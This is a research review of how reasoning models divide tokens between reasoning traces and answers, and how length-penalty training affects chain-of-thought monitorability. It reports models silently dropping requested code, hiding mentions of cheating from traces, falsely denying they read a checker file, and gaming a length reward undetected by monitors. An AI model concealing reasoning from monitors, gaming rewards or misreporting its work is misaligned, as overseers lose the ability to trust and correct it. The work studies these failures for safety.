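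Once a longer answer stops improving accuracy, every further token should go to reasoning. In Nie and colleagues' mathematics tests, accuracy stopped improving at about 256–512 answer tokens, and their system allowed 4,096 tokens for reasoning and 512 for the answer. The researchers chose that split, so it shows a sensible way to divide the tokens but not how a model divides them when asked to be brief.

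Additional reasoning tokens also help less as their number grows. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a model's accuracy on questions with images at limits from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Successive doublings of the limit added 6.1, 4.6, 2.9 and 0.8 percentage points. At the smallest limit, the model scored 61.6%, compared with 68.9% with no thinking.

Nie and colleagues found a larger gap on grade-school mathematics. With a shared limit of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B solved 56.9% of problems with its trace on and 93.1% with it off, mainly because the limit cut off so many traces. Under a tight limit, dropping the trace can work better than preserving it.

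*The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) models reasoning as worth nothing until it passes a threshold, after which its value rises quickly. Below the threshold, one more token looks worthless even if a thousand more would solve the problem. Comparing the value of one more reasoning token with that of one more answer token can therefore lead to the wrong split between the two, and the only safe method is to compare the total value of each possible split.

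Models probably don't balance these values when they respond to a prompt. Qwen3-14B shortened its trace by a similar amount whether the stated limit was 512 or 16,384 tokens. A model that weighed each token would have shortened it a lot for the first limit and hardly at all for the second. Models also leave unnecessary reasoning in their traces. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) cites a finding that DeepSeek-R1's responses to competition mathematics problems were nearly five times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, with comparable accuracy. Training may instead have taught models a cruder preference for preserving the trace.

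### The order of writing

A model writes its trace before its answer and doesn't fix the trace's length in advance. *Fuel Gauge* (2026) describes a series of steps, in each of which the model either writes another word or ends the trace. Once the answer begins, the trace can't get any shorter, so a model that has already written too much can follow the instruction to be brief only by shortening the answer.

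Models' internal activations seem to contain a rough estimate of output length, which weakens this explanation. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained simple linear probes to predict output length from these activations. On grade-school mathematics, a probe applied to Llama-3.1-8B before it had written anything was off by an average of 42 tokens, compared with 59 for always guessing the median. *LARFT* (2026) also recovered the eventual length from activations at the first token, and the length so far from activations at the last.

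The estimate also changes as the model writes. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, the predicted remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens. At comparable positions without that word, it fell by about one. Merzouk and colleagues caution that the probe may be reacting to the word itself rather than to the extra work ahead. Their main tests also used models with no separate trace and excluded any output that hit the length cap.

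The signal is weaker for real traces. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, divided each trace into tenths and trained probes to identify which tenth a token came from. The probes were right 27–36% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but only 13–25% of the time on traces longer than 16,000 tokens. Some of this accuracy may come from the token's absolute position alone, since a token 200 words into a trace is usually near the start.

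A model can also encode a length without using it much, as Qwen3-14B did with the limits that Carlon and colleagues announced. An outside count may help more. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) reports better control over length when models were given a count at the end of each sentence. Training can also help models control length even though they write from left to right. *L1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to keep to a requested length.

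Unlike a model that writes from left to right, DiffusionGemma fills in all positions together and refines them over several steps. In an example from *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), it had to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one step, it had marked everything beyond position 55 as empty, and the finished response had 50 tokens. If writing order is what keeps the reasoning trace from being shortened, a reasoning model built this way should be able to shorten the trace and the visible answer together.

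Long traces can also make the answer less likely to follow instructions, which works against this explanation. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, found that step-by-step reasoning often reduces a model's attention to the words of the instruction. Fu and colleagues tried to fix this by repeating the instruction at the end of the trace. The share of prompts on which Qwen3-32B followed every rule rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its mathematics accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. After a long trace, a model may therefore fail to shorten its answer at all.

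### Habits from reinforcement learning

Training on thousands of problems may give a model a fixed style of reasoning that a sentence in the prompt barely changes. The small, nearly constant cuts in Qwen3-14B's traces fit this explanation, as does the fact that effort settings work. Raschka explains that DeepSeek V4's instruction for maximum effort has a large effect because DeepSeek trained the model with that instruction and a weaker length penalty. The instruction would not have the same effect on a model without that training. Huang and colleagues explained gpt-oss-20b's unusually large cut in a similar way.

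Fu and colleagues come closest to a before-and-after test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics in several ways and measured how often it followed every rule in a prompt. The rules covered length, language, format and set phrases.

| Training | Followed every rule | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Imitation of long traces | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
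| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a format reward | 14.5% | 24.8% |

Reinforcement learning alone lowered compliance by about a third, but imitating another model's long traces lowered it by half. Reinforcement learning after imitation made almost no difference. If models acquire a fixed style, they may get much of it from copying traces rather than from reinforcement learning. This evidence is indirect, because the scores were low to begin with and don't measure length or the trace separately.

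Asking Qwen3-14B for a concise strategy shortened its traces much more than naming a number of tokens did, so the reasoning style can't be completely fixed. A model may have several styles and switch between them only when the prompt uses the right words.

### When the pattern is a defect

If "be brief" ordinarily refers to the answer, shortening the answer is correct when the user wants less to read. If the user wanted a lower bill instead, the model has misunderstood the request, and a clearer prompt should fix that.

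The value of tokens can justify shortening the answer first, but only if V includes everything the reader cares about. Suppose the third block of the answer in the invented example contained a caveat worth 10 points to the reader instead of 1. With a limit of 900 tokens, the best response would then keep 300 tokens of answer and 600 of reasoning. Deleting the caveat would harm the reader, but a model trained only to be correct might still do it, because its reward placed no value on the caveat.

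When a request for brevity covers the reasoning or the total, a model that shortens the visible answer first fails to follow a clear instruction. This is true whether the cause is grading, habit or the order of writing, though a running count might fix the problem if the cause is the order of writing. An overseer who reads the traces may still welcome the pattern, because a trace that stays long leaves more text to check.

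### Tests that would separate the explanations

Each test below would need separate token counts for the trace and the answer.

| Test | Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a brief answer, brief reasoning or just brevity | Ordinary meaning | The cut follows the channel named, and brevity alone cuts the answer |
| Say that the reason is a small screen or a token bill | Ordinary meaning | The token bill moves the cut to the trace |
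| Train two copies, checking length in the answer only or in all the text | Grading | Only the second copy shortens its trace on request |
| Use easy and hard problems whose traces are normally equally long | Value of tokens | The trace shrinks less on the hard problems |
| Insert a running token count into the trace | Order | The trace shrinks much more than without the count |
| Set a total limit and supply a short or long finished trace | Order | The answer is shorter after the long trace |
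| Test versions saved throughout reinforcement learning | Habit | Requests shorten the reasoning less as training continues |

The difficulty test needs to compare traces of equal length, because hard problems usually lead to longer traces and length alone could make an instruction harder to follow. Kwon and colleagues found lower compliance on harder questions, but this is only weak evidence that models avoid cutting useful reasoning, because most of the instructions in their study had nothing to do with length.

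Saved versions of the model from different points in training would also help to distinguish grading from habit. If the model shortened its reasoning on request early in training and later stopped, training probably overrode an ability the model already had. If it never shortened its reasoning on request but got better at shortening its answers, it probably never learned that such requests apply to its reasoning.

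Researchers could test for concealment by giving a model several facts that are about equally long and equally important to the task, one of which reflects badly on its work. Under all five explanations, a brief answer could leave facts out, but the model would have no reason to drop the embarrassing one more often than the others. If the model did omit that fact more often, and the gap widened when it was asked to be brief, brevity alone would not explain the omission.

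## Experiments that train with a length penalty

Prompting most models to be brief shortens the reasoning trace by less than a third, while training with a length penalty can remove more than half of a model's whole output. The usual penalty applies to the combined length of the trace and the answer, so a model can get the same reward by shortening either. On mathematics problems, nearly all of the reduction seems to come from the trace, but in one experiment a model also left requested code out of its answer.

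### One reward for both channels

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, proposed a simple version of the penalty. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward R:

R = correct × (1 − α·σ(z))

z = (length − mean) / standard deviation

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Length is measured over the whole output. The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of the correct attempts at the same problem, so the long outputs that a hard problem needs are compared only with each other. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any z into a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

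Suppose α is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 1,000 tokens. The average output has 4,500 tokens, 4,000 in the trace and 500 in the answer.

| Length of a correct output | z | σ(z) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 4,500 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 4,200 | −0.3 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| 3,000 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.93 |

Cutting 300 tokens from the average output raises the reward from 0.80 to about 0.83, whether the tokens come from the trace or the answer. Those 300 tokens would be 60% of the answer but only 7.5% of the trace. Cutting 1,500 tokens raises the reward to about 0.93, and at least 1,000 of them must come from the trace because the answer has only 500.

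Cutting the trace is riskier than cutting the visible answer because it can make the answer wrong, and a wrong answer gets no reward. With these numbers, saving 1,500 tokens raises the expected reward as long as the chance of a correct answer falls by less than about 14% in relative terms, for example from 90% to 78%. For a saving of 300 tokens, the limit is about 4%. Deleting an explanation from the visible answer carries no such risk if the checker reads only the final result, but the trace has far more text to cut.

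The training algorithm doesn't distinguish between the channels either. It compares each attempt's reward with the average for the other attempts at the same problem, then applies the difference equally to every token in the attempt. If an attempt earns an above-average reward because its trace was short, training reinforces its answer too, even if the answer was long.

The reward also depends on the current average length, so once outputs average 800 tokens, an 800-token output earns 0.80 again. Suppose 300 of those tokens are in the trace and 500 in the answer, and output lengths have a standard deviation of 200 tokens. Cutting 200 tokens from the answer would now raise the reward to 0.89, a bigger gain than cutting 300 tokens brought at the start. The pressure to shorten the answer should therefore grow as the trace gets shorter.

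Many developers divide each attempt's difference from the average reward by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes the penalty much stronger than one would expect from α. If all the attempts are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest attempt then scores (α/2) / (α/√12) = √3. Because α cancels out, a tiny penalty affects training as much as a large one. When Arora and Zanette tried dividing by the standard deviation, output length fell quickly and accuracy dropped sharply, so they left that step out.

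### Which channel shrank

Arora and Zanette trained two small DeepSeek models on about 3,200 mathematics problems. The table shows average output length and accuracy for the larger one, which has 7 billion parameters. AIME 2024 is a competition with only 30 problems, so its accuracy figures are noisy.

| α | GSM8K tokens | Accuracy | MATH500 tokens | Accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
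| Before training | 1,626 | 92.6% | 4,044 | 93.3% | 13,173 | 55.7% |
| 0 | 1,346 | 93.6% | 3,340 | 92.7% | 11,725 | 53.7% |
| 0.1 | 813 | 91.7% | 2,824 | 92.1% | 10,893 | 51.3% |
| 0.2 | 249 | 88.9% | 1,978 | 88.3% | 9,209 | 53.3% |
| 0.4 | 106 | 82.3% | 1,719 | 83.3% | 9,832 | 51.3% |

The strongest penalty cut output by 93% on grade-school problems but by only 25% on competition problems. In a May 2025 revision of the paper, Arora and Zanette suggest that this is because reasoning models waste more tokens on easy questions. Outputs also shrank with no penalty, which they attribute to their training software dividing each output's contribution by its length. When they removed that division, the shrinkage disappeared. The fair baseline is therefore the α = 0 row.

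These lengths combine the trace and the answer, but the paper prints one pair of complete outputs, for the question "What is 1+1?" Before training, the trace filled more than a page, with apples, number lines, Boolean algebra and Roman numerals. After training with α = 0.4, it had three sentences. The visible answer grew from about 20 words to about 30 because the trained model set out the addition as numbered steps. All of the shortening in this example therefore came from the trace.

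That can't hold for every question. The same model averaged 106 tokens on GSM8K for the trace and answer together. If its answers were originally worked solutions of a few hundred tokens, they must have shrunk too.

In theory, the reward protects neither the reasoning nor the visible answer from being shortened. Arora and Zanette prove that an idealised model, one that can learn to give any response to any problem, would maximise the reward by always producing the shortest correct output. For a mathematics problem, that would be the result with no reasoning. Real models need some reasoning to reach the correct answer, which seems to be why they keep part of the trace.

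Training can also favour short outputs without an explicit penalty. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B attempt 3,000 training problems four times each and fine-tuned it on the two shortest correct attempts per problem. Lorup then repeated the process on the fine-tuned model with new problems. In about 9% of the training examples, the model instead checked its work by reading its own four attempts and working out the answer again.

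Lorup reports total output and thinking tokens separately, so subtracting thinking tokens from total output gives a rough answer length. The hard set has 1,276 problems, mostly competition mathematics and graduate-level questions. The mixed set has 2,275 problems in mathematics, science, logic, general knowledge and code.

| | Hard set, before | Hard set, after | Mixed set, before | Mixed set, after |
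|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 16,900 | 11,700 | 11,500 | 7,700 |
| Reasoning trace | 16,057 | 10,753 | 10,729 | 6,814 |
| Everything else | about 840 | about 950 | about 770 | about 890 |

The trace shrank by 33% on the hard set and 36% on the mixed set, while the answer stayed about the same length or grew slightly. The totals are rounded to the nearest hundred, so an apparent gain of about 100 tokens could be mostly rounding. Answers may also have looked longer because fewer traces hit the token limit after training, and the software forced a short answer whenever one did. Even so, the answer clearly did not shrink by about a third, as the trace did.

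Prompts seem to have the opposite effect. The reason may be that the answer made up only 5–7% of the original output here, so differences in trace length almost entirely determined which attempt was shortest. A short answer would rarely have helped an attempt to be selected.

The results depend on the starting model. The same recipe cut output by 43% on Qwen3.5-4B but by only 1–4% on Olmo-3-7B-Think, whose outputs were already much shorter. The details of training matter too. As a comparison with the penalty, Arora and Zanette also fine-tuned their 7B model on its shortest correct attempts, and its AIME accuracy fell from 55.7% to 20.0%. Lorup's version of this fine-tuning lost almost no accuracy at its normal token limit, but it used a different model, a lower learning rate and two rounds of fresh attempts.

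A model trained to be brief on mathematics usually becomes briefer on other tasks too. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters and found in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning* that the learned preference for short outputs carried over to other subjects and difficulty levels. A length penalty applied to problems with short answers can therefore affect tasks where the answer is long.

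### What the models stopped writing

To find out which reasoning had disappeared, Lorup forced an answer every 2,048 tokens and treated the answer as fixed once all forced answers from then on matched the final one. These are the average thinking tokens per problem over both sets.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Concise-9B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer was fixed | 5,137 | 4,538 | −12% |
| After the answer was fixed | 7,506 | 3,692 | −51% |
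| Whole trace | 12,643 | 8,229 | −35% |

About 86% of the saving came from cutting the thinking after the answer was fixed, but the model did more than stop sooner. When Lorup stopped the original model on each hard problem at the length where Concise-9B finished, the original solved 866 problems and Concise-9B solved 930. Some of that gap arises because an interrupted trace does worse than one that ends naturally, but Lorup estimates that faster reasoning accounts for about 45 of the 64 extra problems.

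Training with a length penalty lowered accuracy only slightly unless the model had a very large token allowance. With a limit of about 32,000 thinking tokens, Concise-9B scored 82.0% on 8,983 held-out problems, compared with 82.2% for the original model. When Lorup let unfinished traces continue to 80,000 tokens, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems than the original did (margin of error 1 to 49). Fifteen of those 25 were among the 279 competition mathematics problems, where very long reasoning sometimes still led to the answer.

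Some of the deleted text might have helped a monitor. Before training, 50% of traces on the hard set and 59% on the mixed set clearly stated the final answer before the end and then stuck to it. After training, those shares fell to 30% and 39%. A reader of the shorter traces therefore gets fewer explicit signs of what the model has concluded, even though its answers are nearly as accurate. Lorup did not test whether this makes the traces harder to monitor.

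Two researchers looked for wider side effects during a two-week research sprint in early 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B on 2,400 of Arora and Zanette's mathematics problems with the same reward, so the penalty counted both the trace and the answer. Their most compressed model used about 15% of the original number of tokens. When they tried to shorten its output further, the model's abilities began to collapse.

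The length penalty also changed the model's strategy. The sprint researchers gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens containing one misspelling, "independant", and asked how many spelling errors it had. The original model usually recited the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training with α = 0.4, accuracy fell to 84%. In half of its mistakes, the model had checked whole paragraphs at a time and found no errors. With about 100 attempts per model, a gap this large would arise by chance around one time in fifty.

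The model made that choice at the start of its trace, which suggests that the penalty had taught it to prefer approaches that would use fewer tokens, not just to trim its wording. The model could still use the longer approach and went back to it when the researchers asked it to think step by step.

The clearest loss of visible content came in a coding test. In each task, the model received a class, a block of code containing several functions called methods. It had to turn one method into a separate function and return the complete, working code. The researchers ran each task 50 times with their most compressed model, trained for 100 steps with α = 0.4 and then 60 more with α = 0.6.

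Accuracy dropped sharply on two of the tasks. The model wrote the new function correctly and began copying the class, but often stopped just before where the old method had been. The methods after that point needed no changes, so the model left out only code it was supposed to copy. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method needed a change, accuracy fully recovered.

A language model that read the traces could not detect these omissions, because the traces did not mention the decision to leave code out. A simple comparison of the old and new files would have revealed them. The sprint researchers describe the omissions as a nuanced kind of laziness and argue that the model still did the essential work. That is reasonable for a programmer who only wants to see the changes, but the task asked for the complete code, and someone who replaced the old file with the new one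 would lose working methods.

The length penalty probably hurt the answer here and not on mathematics because copied code takes up so many tokens. A rewritten class may run to thousands of tokens, many of them spent copying unchanged methods without any new reasoning. A model that has learned that shorter correct outputs are better may try to save tokens by cutting this copying. The mathematics training never punished this habit, because its problems had short answers and no code to copy.

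Refusals also became terser. The researchers gave three penalised models about 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception. These models refused bluntly more often, and explained their refusals less often, than models trained without a length penalty, and the differences were larger than chance would explain. They complied about as often as before, so the penalty mainly changed how much they explained.

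A test with ordinary requests found no such loss. The researchers gave 100 real user prompts to two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained with α = 0.4 and one with no penalty. A language model judged only the visible answers and found similar rates of confident errors, confusion, bad tone and inappropriate amounts of information. A sample of 100 could miss an uncommon omission, and the judge could not tell whether an answer omitted something that appeared only in the trace.

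### Why two hint tests disagree

Developers worry that a shorter trace will hide what influenced an answer. The sprint researchers used the hint test, which counts only cases where the model switched to a suggested answer, and found that penalised models disclosed the hint more often. They report that Arora and Zanette found the opposite. That finding is not in the February 2025 version of Arora and Zanette's paper, which measured only length and accuracy, so it presumably comes from a later version.

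Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of disclosure. Arora and Zanette searched each trace for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". The sprint researchers had a language model judge whether the trace included a statement that the answer depended on the hint. A trace that mentions the professor's view and then a plan to reason independently counts as disclosure under the word search but not under the language model's judgment.

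An invented set of 100 cases before and after training shows how both results can be true.

| What the trace does | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Does not mention the hint | 20 | 30 |
| Mentions the hint but not as a reason | 45 | 20 |
| Gives the hint as a reason | 35 | 50 |

Mentions fall from 80 to 70, so a keyword search finds less disclosure, but the judge finds more because statements of dependence rise from 35 to 50. Something like this seems to have happened in the real models. When the sprint researchers applied both methods to models that Arora and Zanette had trained, they largely reproduced the earlier results with the keyword search and found the opposite trend with the judge.

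The stricter definition is better for a monitor that needs to know why the model chose its answer. A trace that mentions the professor only to dismiss the hint could mislead a reader about the hint's influence. But a bare mention still has some value, because the reader learns that a hint was present and might be worth checking.

Disclosure rates also differed considerably depending on whether the hint came at the start, middle or end of the prompt. The sprint researchers had to try several positions before they could reproduce the earlier figures. For their main tests, they put the hint in the middle, where it changed the most answers. The effect of position makes it hard to compare rates between studies, but it cannot explain why the two definitions gave opposite trends on the same trained models.

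The increase under the stricter definition appeared in Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model and Arora and Zanette's 7B model. The increase was roughly proportional to how much training had shortened each model's traces on a separate mathematics benchmark.

The shift to shorter traces explains about 41% of the increase in disclosure under the strongest penalty, because the original Qwen3-4B already disclosed more often in short traces. The researchers estimated this share by taking the original model's disclosure rate at each trace length and calculating what its overall rate would be if its traces had the trained model's lengths. The other 59% arose because the trained model disclosed more often than the original in traces of the same length, and the researchers found no convincing reason for this. They caution that further shortening could reverse the trend, since disclosure peaked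 at a particular length in every version of the model.

### Monitoring after other kinds of length training

The largest comparison uses different penalties and different tests. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think on 2,223 competition mathematics problems with three methods:

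- ThinkPrune cuts off every training output at a fixed limit, so outputs that are already short face no extra pressure.
- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and lowers the reward for missing it in either direction.
- The group length penalty compares each output with the shortest and longest attempts at the same problem. It rewards correct outputs for being short, but never rewards a wrong one.

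To test monitorability, Lewis-Lim and colleagues added something to the prompt that could bias the answer and asked a monitor to detect its influence from the trace alone. In one set of tasks, the prompt revealed the user's views, for example through emails or browsing history. The monitor's score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, never fell more than 0.08 below its score on the original model's traces, even when traces were up to 70% shorter. Very short traces still began by summarising the user's profile and relating the answer to it.

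The results were worse on medical questions that included a misleading sentence, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but with L1 and a target of 512 tokens, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

These losses were more closely related to how much shorter the traces were than the same model's original ones. Absolute trace length did not explain them. With the 512-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 compared with 0.83. A developer therefore can't choose one token count that is safe for all models, and needs to check each model against its own original traces.

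The misleading sentence's influence was harder to see in the shortened traces for two reasons. Some traces no longer discussed the sentence. For Qwen3-8B with the 512-token target, the monitor judged that the trace had ignored it in 40% of responses that gave the suggested answer, compared with 6% for the original model. Other traces mentioned the sentence only as agreeing with a medical argument, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". For Qwen3-4B, the share of traces that did this rose from 11% to 37%.

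A keyword search would count the osteosarcoma trace as disclosing the colleagues' view, but a judge looking for dependence on that view would not. This stricter definition of disclosure makes the shortened traces look worse here, but it made them look better in the sprint researchers' tests. The choice of definition can therefore change the direction of the result, though neither definition always favours shorter traces. The studies also differed in the type of penalty, the wording of the hint and the subject of the questions, any of which could matter.

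Lewis-Lim and colleagues use "faithfulness" for something else, namely how far a trace helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. They gave other language models a question, the trained model's answer and a related question, then asked them to predict the answer to the second question with and without the trace. If a is the proportion of correct predictions, the score is:

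gain = (a with trace − a without trace) / (1 − a without trace)

If the trace raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, for instance, the gain would be 9/30, or 30%.

The gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training setting. On Olmo3-7B, L1 shortened traces by around 70% and cut the gain from 38.4% to about 21%. But on Qwen3-8B, the group length penalty shortened traces by 65% and the gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%, so a much shorter trace can be at least as informative.

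Most of the losses came from less consistent answers rather than missing text. On a task that predicts diabetes from patient records, the original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. After training with L1 at a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its traces still named glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose levels reliably. The gain on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. A longer trace would not have helped, because nobody can reliably predict answers that change from one attempt to the next.

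Earlier experiments also produced conflicting results. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues found in 2025 that a word-count penalty had no consistent effect on monitorability. MacDermott's models learned to exploit the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese does not put spaces between words. In 2026, Kaufmann and colleagues found that penalizing traces above a set length reduced monitorability in simple artificial tasks.

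*Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, but OpenAI did not train the models in that study with a length penalty, so the finding doesn't establish how such training affects monitorability. The paper lists length penalties as one reason monitorability might decline in future. Experiments that trained with a length penalty support this prediction only in part. Moderate shortening often left influences visible, but the tightest limits hid some of them.

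These monitoring tests all examine the trace, but a user who sees only the visible answer would have to ask the model what influenced it. The sprint researchers tested something close to this. After the model had followed a hint, they kept its trace in the conversation and asked whether the hint had been a significant input. They also asked it to confirm that it had not relied on the hint, so that a habit of answering yes would not distort the result. When the original trace had mentioned the hint, the penalised model admitted relying on it more often than the original model did. This remained true when both models were given the original model's trace, so the difference did not come only from what the penalised model had written earlier.

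## Attempts to train the two channels separately

A model can reduce a penalty on total length by shortening either its reasoning or its answer. A developer who wants short answers and full reasoning could instead penalise only the length of the answer. This works only if the penalty doesn't also change the reasoning, and experiments with penalties on content suggest that it often does. A change in one channel caused by training pressure on the other is called spillover.

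### Penalties that reach the trace

*Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note from July 2025, describes training Qwen3-4B on puzzles about which objects set off a detector. The model reasoned in its trace, then gave an answer with a short explanation. It lost reward if the explanation contained the word "detector". The researchers did not score the trace, but in some runs the word disappeared from there too.

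The same thing happened with mentions of cheating, which matter more than the loss of one word. The researchers made another puzzle impossible to solve honestly, so the model had to alter the file that checked its answer or read the answer from it. When they penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, it almost vanished from the trace, although the model still read the answer from a variable with that name. They then stopped penalising the phrase and instead penalised output that a language model judged to be talking about reading the file. In most attempts, the model now read the file and claimed in the same turn that it couldn't. The researchers saw the effect with the first phrases they tried banning.

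The follow-up paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, came out in November 2025 and appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It gives two reasons why training on answers can also change the trace. First, the same network writes both channels, so a model that learns not to mention cheating in its answers may stop mentioning it in the trace too. Second, the model writes the trace before the answer, and a trace that never mentions cheating makes the answer less likely to mention it. Answers that don't mention cheating earn more reward, and training reinforces every token in the attempt, including the trace.

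Each cause has its own remedy. "Mind and face" uses one model to write the trace and another to write the output, so habits that the output model learns can't carry over to the trace. "Reward targeting" removes the output penalty from the reward for trace tokens, so that reward depends only on the task. A developer needs both remedies to address both causes, because training two separate models would still reinforce traces that lead to approved outputs, and reward targeting still leaves one network writing both the trace and the output.

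The paper tests the penalties and remedies in three environments, with results averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Penalised in the output | Effect on the trace | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle whose answer the model can find only in the checking script (Qwen3-8B) | The word "verifier" or, in other runs, talk of reading the script | Fewer mentions of reading the answer | No spillover, high reward |
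| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial (Qwen-14B) | The fully expanded derivative | The expanded derivative vanished | Most of it returned, same reward |
| Questions with random answers that a hint gives away (Qwen3-4B) | Mentioning the hint | Far fewer mentions of the hint | Mentions near the unpenalised level, reward near zero |

The results on the puzzle and the hint questions show concealment, because the model could not reliably succeed without the behaviour it had stopped mentioning. On the polynomial task, however, the penalty on the output changed how the model reasoned. Its new traces may have been honest, since it could factor the derivative with the product rule without ever writing the expanded form.

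The paper's abstract calls the remedies a Pareto improvement over ordinary training, which would mean they improve monitorability or task performance without harming the other. The results fit that description on the first two tasks but not on the hint questions, the task most like the hint test. On those questions, either remedy alone kept the hint visible in the trace but lowered the reward, and using both removed nearly all of the reward.

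### Deriving the effect of a length penalty

These experiments penalised content, but the same reasoning applies to length. What follows is a derivation, not an experimental result.

Let R and A be the lengths of the trace and the answer, T the reward for the task, and λ the charge per token. A penalty on answer length alone gives a reward of T − λA. Training then moves the model's weights along the policy gradient, which Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, write as a sum over every token in the trace and the output. The penalty contributes two terms:

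−λ E[A × ∇log p(trace | prompt)]  ← **reaches the trace**

−λ E[A × ∇log p(answer | prompt, trace)]

E is the average over attempts, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the weights. The marked term reinforces traces that tend to come before short answers. Suppose half of the traces include a plan for the answer and lead to 200-token answers, while the other half lead to 400-token answers. The average is 300 tokens, so with λ = 0.001 the attempts with a plan score 0.1 above average and the others 0.1 below. Training therefore makes planning more common, even though nobody scored the traces directly.

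The penalty could make traces longer or shorter. If short answers usually follow short traces, both channels will tend to shrink, but if the model has to draft and edit to produce a short answer, its traces may grow. A developer could roughly predict the effect by measuring the correlation between R and A across attempts at the same problem.

Reward targeting deletes the marked term. This also removes the reward for planning a short answer, which might make it harder for the model to learn to write one.

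Now suppose the developer penalises only the trace, with a reward of T − λR. The term that would reach the answer is:

−λ E[R × ∇log p(answer | prompt, trace)]

The trace is complete before the answer begins, so R is the same for every answer that could follow it. Averaging over those answers gives:

R × Σ p ∇log p = R × ∇Σp = R × ∇1 = 0

Long and short answers that follow the same trace incur the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't favor either. The expected direct gradient on the answer tokens is therefore zero, because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1.

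This holds only on average, and individual updates will still be noisy. It also requires a penalty that doesn't depend on the answer. Arora and Zanette's reward applies the length penalty only to correct outputs, so a version that counted only trace tokens would not cancel exactly. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards causes a similar problem, because it also depends on the answers.

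With those conditions met, a trace penalty can change how the model answers after a given trace only through shared weights. The answers may still change simply because they follow shorter traces. When Zhang and colleagues stopped traces early, for example, the models kept working in the visible solution.

A penalty on the answer can therefore affect the trace through two training routes, compared with one for the reverse effect. This makes it harder to train a model to give short answers without also changing its trace.

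### Rewards that count length

Yan and Hewitt come closest to testing a penalty on answer length alone. They told three open-weight models to answer within a word limit and based the reward only on the word count of the visible output. They rewarded one copy of each model for staying within the limit and another for exceeding it. By the end of training, every copy always did what it was rewarded for.

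The copies rewarded for long answers sometimes wrote three times the limit, while their traces mainly discussed how to stay within it. The reward changed the answers but not the plan stated in the traces. This looks like the reverse of the earlier experiments, in which the penalised content disappeared from both channels, but it makes monitoring no easier. Across this task and two others, a monitor reading the traces flagged only 18% of the attempts that exploited a faulty reward.

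Yan and Hewitt explain that the models mostly reason about what the prompt tells them. As a remedy, they use a language model to describe what the reward favours, based on sample attempts, and then add that description to the training prompts. This raised monitorability by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. Neither measure counts tokens, so it remains unclear whether an answer-only reward makes traces longer or shorter.

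NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a training stage in which a judge scored only the final answers, for helpfulness. Responses quickly grew longer, mostly in the reasoning traces, probably because longer reasoning produced answers the judge preferred. Rewarding the answers thus had a spillover effect on trace length, although the reward was for quality, not brevity.

To stop the growth, NVIDIA added separate length bonuses for the two channels. For each channel, the model's attempts at the same prompt receive a weight:

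w = 1 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

The shortest attempt gets a weight of 1 and the longest gets 0. NVIDIA subtracts the group's average weight, multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to the reward. Traces and answers have the same multiplier, so cutting a token earns more in whichever varies less in length. Suppose the traces in a group differ by up to 3,000 tokens and the answers by up to 300. Cutting 300 tokens from the longest answer would earn 0.5, while cutting 300 from the longest trace would earn 0.05. A penalty on total length would reward both cuts equally. A developer who wants to protect the answer from being shortened would have to lower its multiplier.

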